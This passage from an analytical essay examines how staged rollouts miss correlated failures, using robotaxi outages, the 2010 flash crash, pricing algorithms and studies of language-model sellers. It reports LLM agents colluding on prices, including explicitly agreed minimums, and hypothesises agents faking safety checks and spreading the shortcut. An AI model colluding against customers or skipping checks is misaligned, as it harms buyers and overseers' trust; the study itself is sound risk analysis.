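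Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want operators to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Waymo, by contrast, argued in its filing to the state that a new 30-day attestation makes sense for newcomers but not for an established operator that is expanding, because its vehicles already have "on-road experience". This applies the gradual-exposure argument to regulation. Waymo's experience is good evidence that its cars can drive, but much weaker evidence that the people who support them can keep up during an event like the power cut, and a larger fleet puts more strain on those people.

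### What road miles can show

The usual statistical case for driverless cars is based on miles driven without a crash. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, gives a benchmark of 275 million miles without a death. The figure follows from the rule of three and an American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance, while 2,500 cars would take six months. Growth therefore makes this kind of evidence much easier to collect, and Waymo had passed 100 million driverless miles by the time of the power cut.

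The calculation assumes that every mile has the same chance of failure, whatever happens on the others. This is reasonable for many crashes, since a car that misjudges a left turn in Phoenix does not make another car misjudge one in Austin, but it is wrong for correlated failures.

In a fleet of 1,000 cars that drive around the clock, each car might get stuck in traffic once every 10,000 hours on average. If the cars get stuck at random times, the city has one stranded car about every ten hours, with little effect on traffic. If all 1,000 get stuck together, it happens only about once every 14 months but can paralyse the city, even though the number of failures per mile is the same.

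The failures are also harder to predict when they happen together. After six weeks, or about 1,000 hours, the fleet with scattered failures has had around 100 of them, so its operator knows the rate fairly well. The fleet whose cars fail together has about a 90% chance of having had none. In that case, its operator has a million car-hours without a failure and, by the rule of three, would conclude that a car gets stuck at most three times per million hours, when the true rate is 100 per million.

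Adding cars in the same city does not solve this, because fifty cars and a thousand cars are exposed to the same number of power cuts in a year. The method of Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini has the same limit. Their example runs one car for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine, which gives 13 vehicle-months of driving but only three months of evidence about the local electricity supply. Sending the nine cars to nine cities would help, because each city has its own power cuts.

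For this kind of failure, the operator should count events instead of miles. If Waymo had come through three earlier outages without trouble, that record would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% per outage, and the bound would apply only to outages and fleets of the same size. A simulated drill would be more informative. The operator could send its remote staff as many requests as the whole fleet might make in a blackout and measure how long the answers take. Experts quoted by Smart Cities Dive (2025) considered the failure foreseeable, and a paper published two months before it had urged cities and companies to check emergency readiness in advance.

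### Wuhan, March 2026

Spreading cars across cities gives no protection against an event inside the operator's own systems that affects every car. Such an event probably caused the best documented fleet-wide stoppage of 2026, which involved Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. On 31 March, its cars began stopping in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

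One passenger was stuck on an elevated ring road, and his 20-minute journey took nearly two hours, as Wang reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026). Nobody answered his calls to customer service. Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars, though police reported no injuries.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central computers than had a fault in their driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the same explanation and adds that the lost connection triggered a safety rule that made each car stop where it was. Baidu had not published a cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

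If that explanation is right, ten cars would have stopped just as a hundred did. A small stage would therefore have exposed the fault if the connection had failed during it, or if engineers had cut the connection on purpose. The rescue, however, did depend on the number of stopped cars. The Associated Press reported that a message on one car's screen said staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. A crew may be able to reach one broken-down car in five minutes, but it can't reach a hundred scattered across a city that quickly.

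Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day. China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026) and resumed in July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*, 2026). In August the cars returned to some of Wuhan's suburban districts, where the roads are simpler. A draft national standard would require a driverless car to handle a lost connection or an unresponsive remote team with its own systems. That rule would have addressed the likely cause in Wuhan and much of the trouble in San Francisco, because a car that can always get itself out of traffic does not need a person to answer within seconds.

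Cars can also fail together because they run the same software. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on a California freeway. Nobody was hurt. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that, after a further incident the next day, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways and the company suspended freeway rides in every city that had them. Three copies of one program could easily misread the same site, which three human drivers probably would not all do. A safety record that counts the three errors as independent would therefore misjudge what will happen at the next unusual site.

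## The stock market flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% in four and a half minutes and recovered most of that loss within about twenty. No news explained either move. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day, and the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Unlike the robotaxis that stopped together in Wuhan, which all belonged to one company, the programs trading that afternoon belonged to hundreds of firms, and most of the programs seem to have worked as designed.

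### How prices fell

The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). It begins with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. One contract was then worth a little over $50,000.

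Prices had been slipping all day on worries about Greek debt, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The press soon identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

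The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and hold very little, and arbitrageurs, who bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. When the high-frequency traders tried to sell what they had bought, they found few buyers who would hold the contracts, so they sold to each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

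This passing back and forth counted as volume, so the algorithm sold faster. Meanwhile, buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of that morning's number. At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

Individual shares kept falling for several minutes. Many firms had set their systems to stop trading when prices moved too strangely, and once those firms stopped, there were almost no buyers for ordinary sell orders. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49, and at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

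### The feedback loop in numbers

The 9% limit was less cautious than it looks, because it slowed the algorithm in a quiet market but let it sell faster as trading volume rose. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) reports that traders exchanged about 5,900 E-mini contracts a minute in the three days before the crash. At that pace the algorithm would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and needed well over two hours to finish, but on 6 May it finished in about twenty minutes.

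The weakness of the limit is that volume counts how often contracts change hands, which says little about how many people want to keep them. Suppose that all other trading stays at 6,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the algorithm sells changes hands r times, including the first sale, before it reaches somebody who keeps it. If the volume in one minute is V, the volume in the next is

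6,000 + 0.09 × r × V.

| Times each contract changes hands (r) | Volume per minute, once it settles | Algorithm's sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,600 | 590 | 2 hours 6 minutes |
| 5 | 10,900 | 980 | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| 10 | 60,000 | 5,400 | 14 minutes |
| 12 | never settles | keeps rising | – |

When r is above 1/0.09, or about 11, each minute's selling generates enough volume to make the next minute's selling faster.

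A cautious firm might have tried the algorithm on 1% of the order first. On an ordinary day, it would have sold those 750 contracts in under two minutes. The fast traders could have held them all without passing any on, so r would have stayed close to 1. The trial would have correctly shown that the algorithm sold promptly and at a fair price for an order of that size.

The loop can't be the whole explanation, though, because fast selling did the damage only while buyers were missing. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next six minutes, at about 6,700 a minute, while the price was recovering.

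### An earlier sale of the same size

The same company had made a sale this large within the previous year, and the market had absorbed it. According to the staff report, the company took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts that time. It had entered some orders by hand and used several algorithms that also took account of price and time. On 6 May it sold about fifteen times as fast, using a single algorithm that ignored price and time.

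Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* points out that firms like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without problems. These trades are similar only in a loose sense, since the sale on 6 May produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year. The earlier success involved a slow sale, with people watching the price and plenty of buyers in the market, so it hardly tested the new algorithm.

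### The dispute over causes

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts involved, and sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. They used the three days before the crash to identify accounts that bought and sold all day while holding only small positions, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounted for about a third of the trading on those days and a slightly smaller share on 6 May.

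The researchers then compared, second by second, how the 16 accounts' holdings moved with the price, and found no significant change in the pattern as the market fell. The fast traders kept buying small amounts and quickly selling them again. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and those of the slower market makers never exceeded 1,500. Yet in the minutes before the crash, investors who were reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors who were adding to theirs bought.

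This is a problem for monitoring rollouts, because an engineer who had watched those 16 programs for three days and set an alarm for any change in their behavior would probably have received no alert during the crash. The fast traders still contributed to the fall by selling about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as the price dropped further. The staff report drew on an early version of this research, so the two accounts don't independently confirm each other.

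Menkveld (2017) emphasises the link between markets. Normally, arbitrageurs connect a large seller of futures to buyers in other markets by buying the futures and quickly reselling there. When that link weakens, the seller reaches only buyers in the futures market. If that happened on 6 May, a test of the algorithm in the E-mini market alone would have left out the cross-market arbitrage that helped make large sales safe.

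Five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London, with spoofing. A spoofer places orders intending to cancel them, to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao's program ran for over four hours on 6 May and changed its orders more than 81,000 times, while only 81 contracts traded. Its orders made up 20–29% of everything on offer in the E-mini. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 and admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that he received a year of home detention after prosecutors asked the judge to spare him prison.

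The plea establishes that he spoofed the market, but it is weaker evidence that he caused the crash. He had used these methods for years without setting off anything comparable. He also cancelled the program's orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about two minutes before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, reconstructed the waiting orders millisecond by millisecond and judged it "highly unlikely" that he could have caused the crash. His orders were several steps from the current price, and orders that far away had almost no relation to how prices moved next. Aldrich and his colleagues could not rule out that some firm's program monitored such orders and left the market because of them.

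Aldrich and colleagues found the data consistent with the staff report's explanation that a very large order was executed in a damaging way in a nervous market. This remains the best supported explanation. They also built a simulation in which the chance of a flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who take up available orders to slower investors who trade on what they think shares are worth. If the real market works like that, a few such fast traders would do no harm, and their record would be little evidence of how a market full of them would behave.

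### August 2007

Programs can also bring prices down together without trading at high speed. In August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares by computer lost enormous sums within days. Khandani and Lo's *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* quotes the finance chief of the investment bank Goldman Sachs describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If daily returns followed a bell curve, nobody would ever see even one such day, so several in a row mean that the model behind the calculation was wrong.

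The funds kept their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated portfolios built on five common ways of valuing shares and checked when these lost money. The losses pointed to a brief wave of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. They inferred that funds with similar holdings were selling them to reduce their debts. They also simulated a simple market-making strategy. It lost heavily in the week of 6 August but was profitable before and after, which suggested that the firms that normally stand ready to buy had pulled back from 8 August.

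A hypothetical example shows why a fund would not have seen the danger in its own records. Suppose that selling one fund's portfolio lowers the prices of its shares by 1%, and that each fund must sell if it loses 5%. If three funds hold the same shares and one sells, the other two lose 1% and don't have to sell. If thirty funds hold them and five happen to sell in the same week, the other twenty-five lose 5% and must sell too, which lowers prices by another 25%. Each fund could have tested its strategy on decades of prices and found it safe, because the test would not have included the other twenty-nine funds.

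This account rests on simulated portfolios, and Khandani and Lo call their conclusions conjectures. But it shows how firms can create a shared risk without any contact, by reasoning well from the same data. Copies of one language model tend to make similar choices, so they could create such a risk more easily.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, and its failure needed no interaction. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent customers' orders to exchanges, and a technician missed one of them. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, and the eighth server still had that function. When the market opened, that server kept sending orders without registering that the customers' orders had already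 been filled. In trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight traded 397 million shares.

One faulty server would have caused Knight's losses even on the calmest trading day of the year. Knight lost an average of about $170,000 a second over the 45 minutes. If it had first sent a few live orders through all eight servers, with an automatic stop at a loss of $1 million, it would have lost about $1 million and resumed normal trading the same day.

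Knight had installed the code in stages, a few servers at a time over several days. But the switch was off throughout, so the stages didn't test the code, much as Google's faulty quota check passed through every region without running. Engineers then made matters worse by reversing the release. When they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, the old function started on those too.

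A loss limit would have helped much less on 6 May. Waddell & Reed's algorithm was selling what its owner wanted to sell, rather than losing money through a malfunction, and most of the harm fell on other people.

### Circuit breakers

Exchanges do have a protection that acts on the whole market, called a circuit breaker, which automatically halts or restricts trading when prices move too far. The one that stopped the E-mini detects chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. If such a chain would move the price by more than six index points, roughly half a percent, the exchange stops matching buyers with sellers for five seconds, though traders can still place, change or cancel orders. An auction then sets the price at which trading restarts.

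The pause lasted five seconds, which is a long time for these programs. They could not trade contracts with each other during it, so the volume that drove the algorithm stopped, and new buy orders had time to arrive. According to the staff report, the pause ended the fall.

Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the pause caused the recovery. They found that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later since about the start of the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label those trades as late, and the recovery followed immediately. Traders may have come back because they could trust their data again. The pause and the labeling happened so close together that their effects can't be separated using data from one afternoon. The pause didn't protect other markets. More than three minutes after it ended, Accenture's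 shares fell to one cent.

Trading halts have had mixed results since the crash. American regulators added price limits for individual shares and lowered the trigger for a market-wide halt to a 7% fall in the S&P 500. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, that rule stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days. On 16 March, one of those days, the index still finished 12% down. A pause can give buyers time to return when falling prices are causing more selling, but prices can still drop afterwards if the cause is bad news.

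In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in its main share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, when it reached the second limit within minutes of restarting. The authorities withdrew the rule after four trading days. It probably failed because investors who feared being locked in rushed to sell before the next limit, and their selling pushed the market closer to it. Economists call this the magnet effect. A trial on a few shares might well have missed it, because investors could still have sold their other shares.

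A circuit breaker lets an operator of AI agents limit damage even when nobody foresaw the cause. But it requires somebody who can see all the activity and stop it. An exchange can do both because every E-mini trade passes through its computers. Agents that book travel or send messages across the open web have no equivalent central system.

### A simulated market with harmful agents

A simulation can vary a market's size and its mix of traders separately, whereas nobody can rerun 6 May with half as many fast traders. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, September 2026) did this with agents that trade in a shared market and exchange messages over a social network for 30 simulated days. In the main scenario, some agents run a pump-and-dump scheme, talking up an asset and then selling it at the inflated price. A run counts as a collapse if the harmful messages reach a large part of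 the society while either the price is badly distorted or liquidity, the supply of willing buyers and sellers, is under severe stress.

The experiments covered six society sizes, from 100 to 2,000 agents, with twelve runs for each share of harmful agents. Collapse was rare at low shares, then became common over a narrow range. The critical share, at which the chance of collapse reached 50%, was 4.7% in a society of 100 agents (about 5 agents) and 2.2% in a society of 2,000 (44 agents). On the fitted curve, each doubling of the society lowers the critical share by about 14%.

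An operator who tested a closed society of 100 agents, 3 of them harmful, would usually see it survive, although a society of 2,000 with the same 3% would usually collapse. Testing in the full society can also mislead, because the same number of harmful agents does less damage in a larger society. In runs below the collapse point, making the society ten times larger cut the severity by a factor of about eight. Five harmful agents among 2,000 would have little visible effect, and the operator might conclude that such agents do little harm.

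The collapse worked differently from the crash of 2010, because it depended more on how far harmful messages spread than on any loop between selling and prices. When Zhang and colleagues hid the market's reaction from the agents, the critical share hardly changed. When they let harmful messages travel only one step from their source, the chance of collapse never reached 50% in the range they tested. Doubling the average number of connections per agent lowered the critical share by 1.7 percentage points, while making agents more inclined to follow others had little effect.

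The simulation provides little evidence about language models as traders, because at most 10 of the 2,000 agents ran on one and the rest followed fixed behavioural rules. Five other models produced the same pattern, which is unsurprising when so few agents used them. The effect of size also varied with the type of manipulation. Spoofing caused collapse only when about 10–15% of agents were harmful, while wash trading, in which traders fake activity by trading with themselves, caused none at shares up to 12%. These percentages therefore can't be used to set a safe share for a real market, but they are good evidence that a share that is safe at one size may not be safe at another.

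### Official views of AI trading agents

Financial authorities have considered similar risks from AI. In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, the International Monetary Fund expected AI to make markets more efficient in normal times but warned that it could make them faster and more volatile under stress. It advised regulators to review their circuit breakers. A month later the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, warned that widespread use of the same models and data could make firms' trading more alike, which was also the danger in August 2007, though from a different cause.

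In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee suggested that a trading model might learn that periods of stress are profitable and then act to make them more likely. The model could do this without being programmed to manipulate the market, just as pricing software may keep prices high without instructions to collude. A small trial would be unlikely to reveal this behavior, because an agent with little money cannot move the market and so cannot learn to profit from doing so.

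These warnings describe what could happen, but they do not estimate how large a share of trading AI agents could safely handle. A bank that tests one agent with a small sum can measure the agent's profits and errors, but it cannot see how many competitors have given the same model the same instructions. A regulator could begin by asking firms which models their agents use and what would make those agents sell.

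## Pricing algorithms at rival petrol stations

German petrol stations offer rare real-market evidence of what happens when competitors start using similar software. Pricing programs that learn from data became widely available to the stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how these programs affected margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price of fuel. Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets of two or three stations, they rose only if every station had adopted the software.

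No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from prices, which German stations have had to report in real time since 2013. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, explain the method in a summary with the same title. The researchers expected the software to change how often a station changes its price each day, how fast it responds to competitors, and how it reacts to crude oil shocks and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. If at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were advertising the new software.

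Adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average. In markets of two or three stations where all had adopted, margins were almost 40% higher than where none had. A notice from MSI (2024) for a talk by Ershov gives the rise as 30%, so the exact size is uncertain. Margins did not rise where only some of the stations had adopted.

In an earlier working paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins in two-station markets did not start to increase until about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. They then rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

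### Why it takes two

In tacit collusion, prices stay high without any agreement because each seller expects the others to respond to a price cut. The German data fit this account. Once all the stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, a station was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

Fast matching keeps prices up by shortening the time a station gains from a price cut. In an invented example, two stations each sell 500 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents a litre, so each earns €40 an hour. One cuts its price by a cent and takes 200 litres an hour from the other. It now earns 700 × 7 cents, or €49 an hour, until the rival matches the cut, after which both earn €35. If the low prices then last ten hours before both stations raise them again, the first station loses €50 over that period compared with not cutting.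 The cut is therefore profitable only if the rival takes more than about five and a half hours to match it.

- If the rival takes ten hours to match, the station that cut its price gains €90 and then loses €50. The cut was worth making.
- If the rival's software matches in ten minutes, the station gains €1.50 and loses €50. It would have done better to leave the price alone.

When only one station has the software, it can still profit by undercutting its slower rival, so competition continues. When both have it, neither gains from cutting its price.

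### A trial at one station

Suppose a chain tries the software at one station for six months before installing it everywhere. If the rival across the road sets its prices by hand, the German results predict no change in margins, however long the trial lasts. If the rival also uses the software, the results predict no change for about a year. The six-month trial would show no problem in either case.

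The chain might not object to the change even if it noticed it. It bought the software to earn more, and drivers pay for the higher margin, so a 40% rise in margin would probably lead the chain to roll the software out faster.

A larger trial helps less than one might expect. The table is based on the assumptions that stations adopt the software at random and that margins eventually rise by 40% in two-station markets where both stations have it.

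| Stations with the software | Two-station markets where both have it | Average rise in margins across all two-station markets |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 4% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 40% |

Chains encourage their own stations to adopt, so real adoption isn't random, and this can hide the effect on margins for longer. Aral and Shell together have over a quarter of Germany's stations. If a chain avoids placing its stations next to each other, it could equip all of them and create hardly any markets with two adopters. Margins would rise after a second chain did the same, and neither chain's trial would have tested for it.

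To reveal the effect, a rollout stage would have to include all the stations in some local markets and last well over a year. Margins take about a year to start rising, and the operator then needs time to distinguish the rise from normal fluctuations. Most German adopters switched in mid-2017, so their margins would have begun to rise around mid-2018, long after a typical rollout would have finished.

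### How strong the evidence is

The researchers may have misclassified some stations, because a new manager could also change how often a station sets its prices and how fast it reacts. The 2021 version used three signs of adoption instead of four and counted about 30% of stations as adopters, so the classification depends on the signs chosen. The main result still held. The evidence about fast matching is weaker because the researchers had used speed of response to identify adopters, but that can't easily explain why stations matched only price cuts.

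Stations also choose whether to adopt a pricing algorithm, and those that do may differ from the rest, for instance in how well they are managed. To account for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for a decision at its headquarters, which can make adoption cheaper for a station but presumably doesn't know about a new manager in one town. This method, called instrumental variables, isolates the part of adoption that comes from the brand, but it fails if headquarters changed its general pricing policy at the same time. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, rated an early version of the study as "weak positive" evidence and noted that the effects were significant only with this method.

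The cause of the higher margins is the least certain part. Better demand forecasts should also raise margins at stations with no competitors. Margins there did not rise, which points to a change in competition. But nobody outside the companies knows which program each station used. Two rivals might have bought the same one, and its vendor could then have coordinated their prices, deliberately or not. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms, and want regulators to take a census of the software.

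The timing is also hard to reconcile with simulations of programs that learn to collude by trial and error. In the best-known simulations, the programs needed about a million price changes. German stations change their prices about once an hour, so that would take more than a century. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, reduced the number to about 50,000 with a more modern algorithm, but that would still take nearly six years. Even then, only 36% of simulations produced programs that punished price cuts enough to make them unprofitable. Commercial programs start with historical data, which may shorten the process. Alternatively, the German programs may never have learned to collude in this way, and margins may have risen for another reason.

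Sweden provides a partial check on the German finding, because Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, had detailed information on which program each station used. Only a handful used AI, and their margins were somewhat lower on average. This is compatible with the German finding, since with so few adopters, most probably faced rivals without AI. It suggests that a small trial in Germany might also have found lower margins.

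People can also stop software from raising prices. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants chose whether to let a program set their prices. In one version, prices were higher at first but fell in later games as participants overrode the program or undercut its prices, and fewer chose to use it. An early rollout stage would have overstated the harm in that case. The German case may differ because, according to the vendors, most customers let the software run without intervention.

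The German study provides good evidence that the effect of pricing software depends on what competitors use. Its evidence that the programs learned to avoid price cuts is more tentative.

### Language models as sellers

Language models remove the long delay, because they don't have to learn pricing from scratch in each market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Their instructions were to maximise long-term profit and didn't mention cooperating with competitors. The agents could not exchange messages, yet they quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. A later revision of the paper reports the same result with GPT-5.2.

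Fish and colleagues also tested what caused the high prices. They returned a simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with text from another run about the need to avoid a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so reasoning about avoiding a price war was at least part of the cause. Nobody has been able to show this for the German stations.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold goods they had bought at the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny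 through a public listings board.

The agreed minimum prices are plain collusion. The matching is harder to judge, because identical sellers competing hard would also end up with the same prices, and Anthropic does not report how far the matched prices were above cost. The result is still a warning for petrol markets, where programs may be able to follow rivals' prices without exchanging messages. Germany's public price data, for example, help drivers find cheap fuel but also let a pricing program detect a rival's price cut at once.

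*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on mixed markets. Lee put four sellers that could not communicate in a market for 200 rounds, using inexpensive models from four companies, and ran each combination 20 times. Lee measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% on average, four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72%, and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano captured none, but customers did not benefit, because the sellers' prices usually drifted above even the monopoly level.

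Most runs that settled did so within about 30 rounds. If agents changed prices hourly, as German stations do, 30 rounds would take a little over a day. A short rollout stage could therefore reveal the problem if it included the right competitors.

Lee's results also show that checking halfway through a rollout can mislead. Four DeepSeek sellers capture 24% of the gap. Replacing two of them with Claude raises the figure only to 33%, but replacing all four raises it to 79%. With Gemini, replacing two raises it to 73%, and replacing the other two adds nothing. An operator who checked at 50% would have seen all of Gemini's effect but missed most of Claude's. Lee did not test one new seller among three old ones, which would have been closest to a trial at a single station.

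Such a trial might even make the agent look too weak. After the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini sellers cut their own prices in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. In Lee's market, a seller that drops its price from the monopoly level of 2.05 to 1.50 while the others hold theirs increases its profit by about 70%. A human competitor could therefore profit by undercutting the agent. The operator would see the agent lose customers, but would see no sign that four copies of it would keep prices high.

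In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about real markets. They measured how far agents built on DeepSeek-R1 raised prices above the competitive level. Two agents instructed to value long-term profit raised them by 22%. This fell to 10% when one agent pursued only short-term profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its competitor's past prices. An agent facing an older type of learning program raised prices by only 2–8%. Adding a third seller increased the markup to 36%, but it fell to 11% with four sellers and 3% with five.

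Keppo and colleagues suggest that differences between sellers explain why margins at the German stations did not change when only some competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. Such differences seem to protect customers in many cases. But a market is likely to have the most variety early in a rollout, when new agents compete with older programs and people. If most sellers later choose the same product, that protection disappears, and the early results will have been too favourable. A regulator also cannot assume that a particular number of sellers is safe, because Lee's four Claude agents kept prices high in a market of the size where Keppo and colleagues found collusion weakening.

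Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. Testing language models this way could take hours instead of a year, but the test has to match how sellers will use the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents could keep prices high when they set a price every round and saw the full record of their rivals' prices. Agents that worked from summaries and updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves. If a petrol station chain tested the slower kind of agent and later gave it a live feed of competitors' prices, it would need to repeat the test.

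## Epidemic thresholds and harmful behaviour that spreads between agents

Pricing programs affect one another only through the prices they set. Agents that do office work also exchange notes, files and messages, which can spread bad habits. For example, an agent might find that it can finish sooner by marking a safety check as done without doing it, and record this as a tip in its notes. A second agent might then read the notes, start doing the same and pass the tip on. Epidemiologists have studied processes like this for about a century and found that a disease that always dies out when few people can catch it may reach almost everybody when more people can.

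### The threshold

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further agents that one affected agent affects. Suppose that each agent passes notes to ten others, and that a recipient running the same system picks up the habit 40% of the time. At full adoption, R is 10 × 0.4 = 4. During a rollout, only a share p of the recipients run the new system, and the rest use older software that ignores such tips. That leaves 10p recipients who can pick up the habit, so

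R = 10p × 0.4 = 4p.

The first affected agent leads to R more on average, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the average chain, including the first agent, contains

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R) agents.

If R is 1 or more, this sum has no limit. When R is above 1, a chain can keep growing until it runs short of unaffected agents. To find how far it gets, let z be the share of deployed agents that it eventually reaches. Each affected agent makes R transmissions on average, some of them to agents that already have the habit. If these land at random, each deployed agent receives Rz of them on average, and its chance of receiving none is exp(−Rz). The agents that receive none are the ones that escape, so

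z = 1 − exp(−Rz).

| Share of agents running the system (p) | R | Average chain | Share of deployed agents a large outbreak reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 1.04 | – |
| 10% | 0.4 | 1.7 | – |
| 20% | 0.8 | 5 | – |
| 25% | 1 | no limit | – |
| 50% | 2 | no limit | 80% |
| 100% | 4 | no limit | 98% |

Suppose the service has a million users, and one agent in 10,000 discovers the shortcut by itself each month. At the 1% stage, one agent discovers it and about one agent ends up with it. At 20%, twenty discover it and about 100 end up with it. The rate per agent has risen fivefold, which an operator might notice but could easily attribute to harder tasks or less careful users. At 50%, fifty agents discover it and about 400,000 end up with it.

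### Outbreaks that fail to start

A stage can stay quiet even when R is above 1, because R is an average and the first affected agent may pass the behaviour to no others. A quiet stage is therefore weak evidence that R is below 1. A chain dies out if every agent that the first agent directly affects starts a chain that also dies out. If transmissions occur at random, the probability q that a chain dies out therefore satisfies q = exp(−R(1 − q)), which is the earlier equation with z = 1 − q.

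Spread from a single first case dies out about 20% of the time at the 50% stage and 69% of the time at the 30% stage, where R is 1.2. At 30%, spread from three separate first cases would die out in all three about a third of the time. An operator who paused there and had three such cases could see all of them die out, conclude that the behaviour does not spread, and move on to full release.

### Secondary cases as a warning

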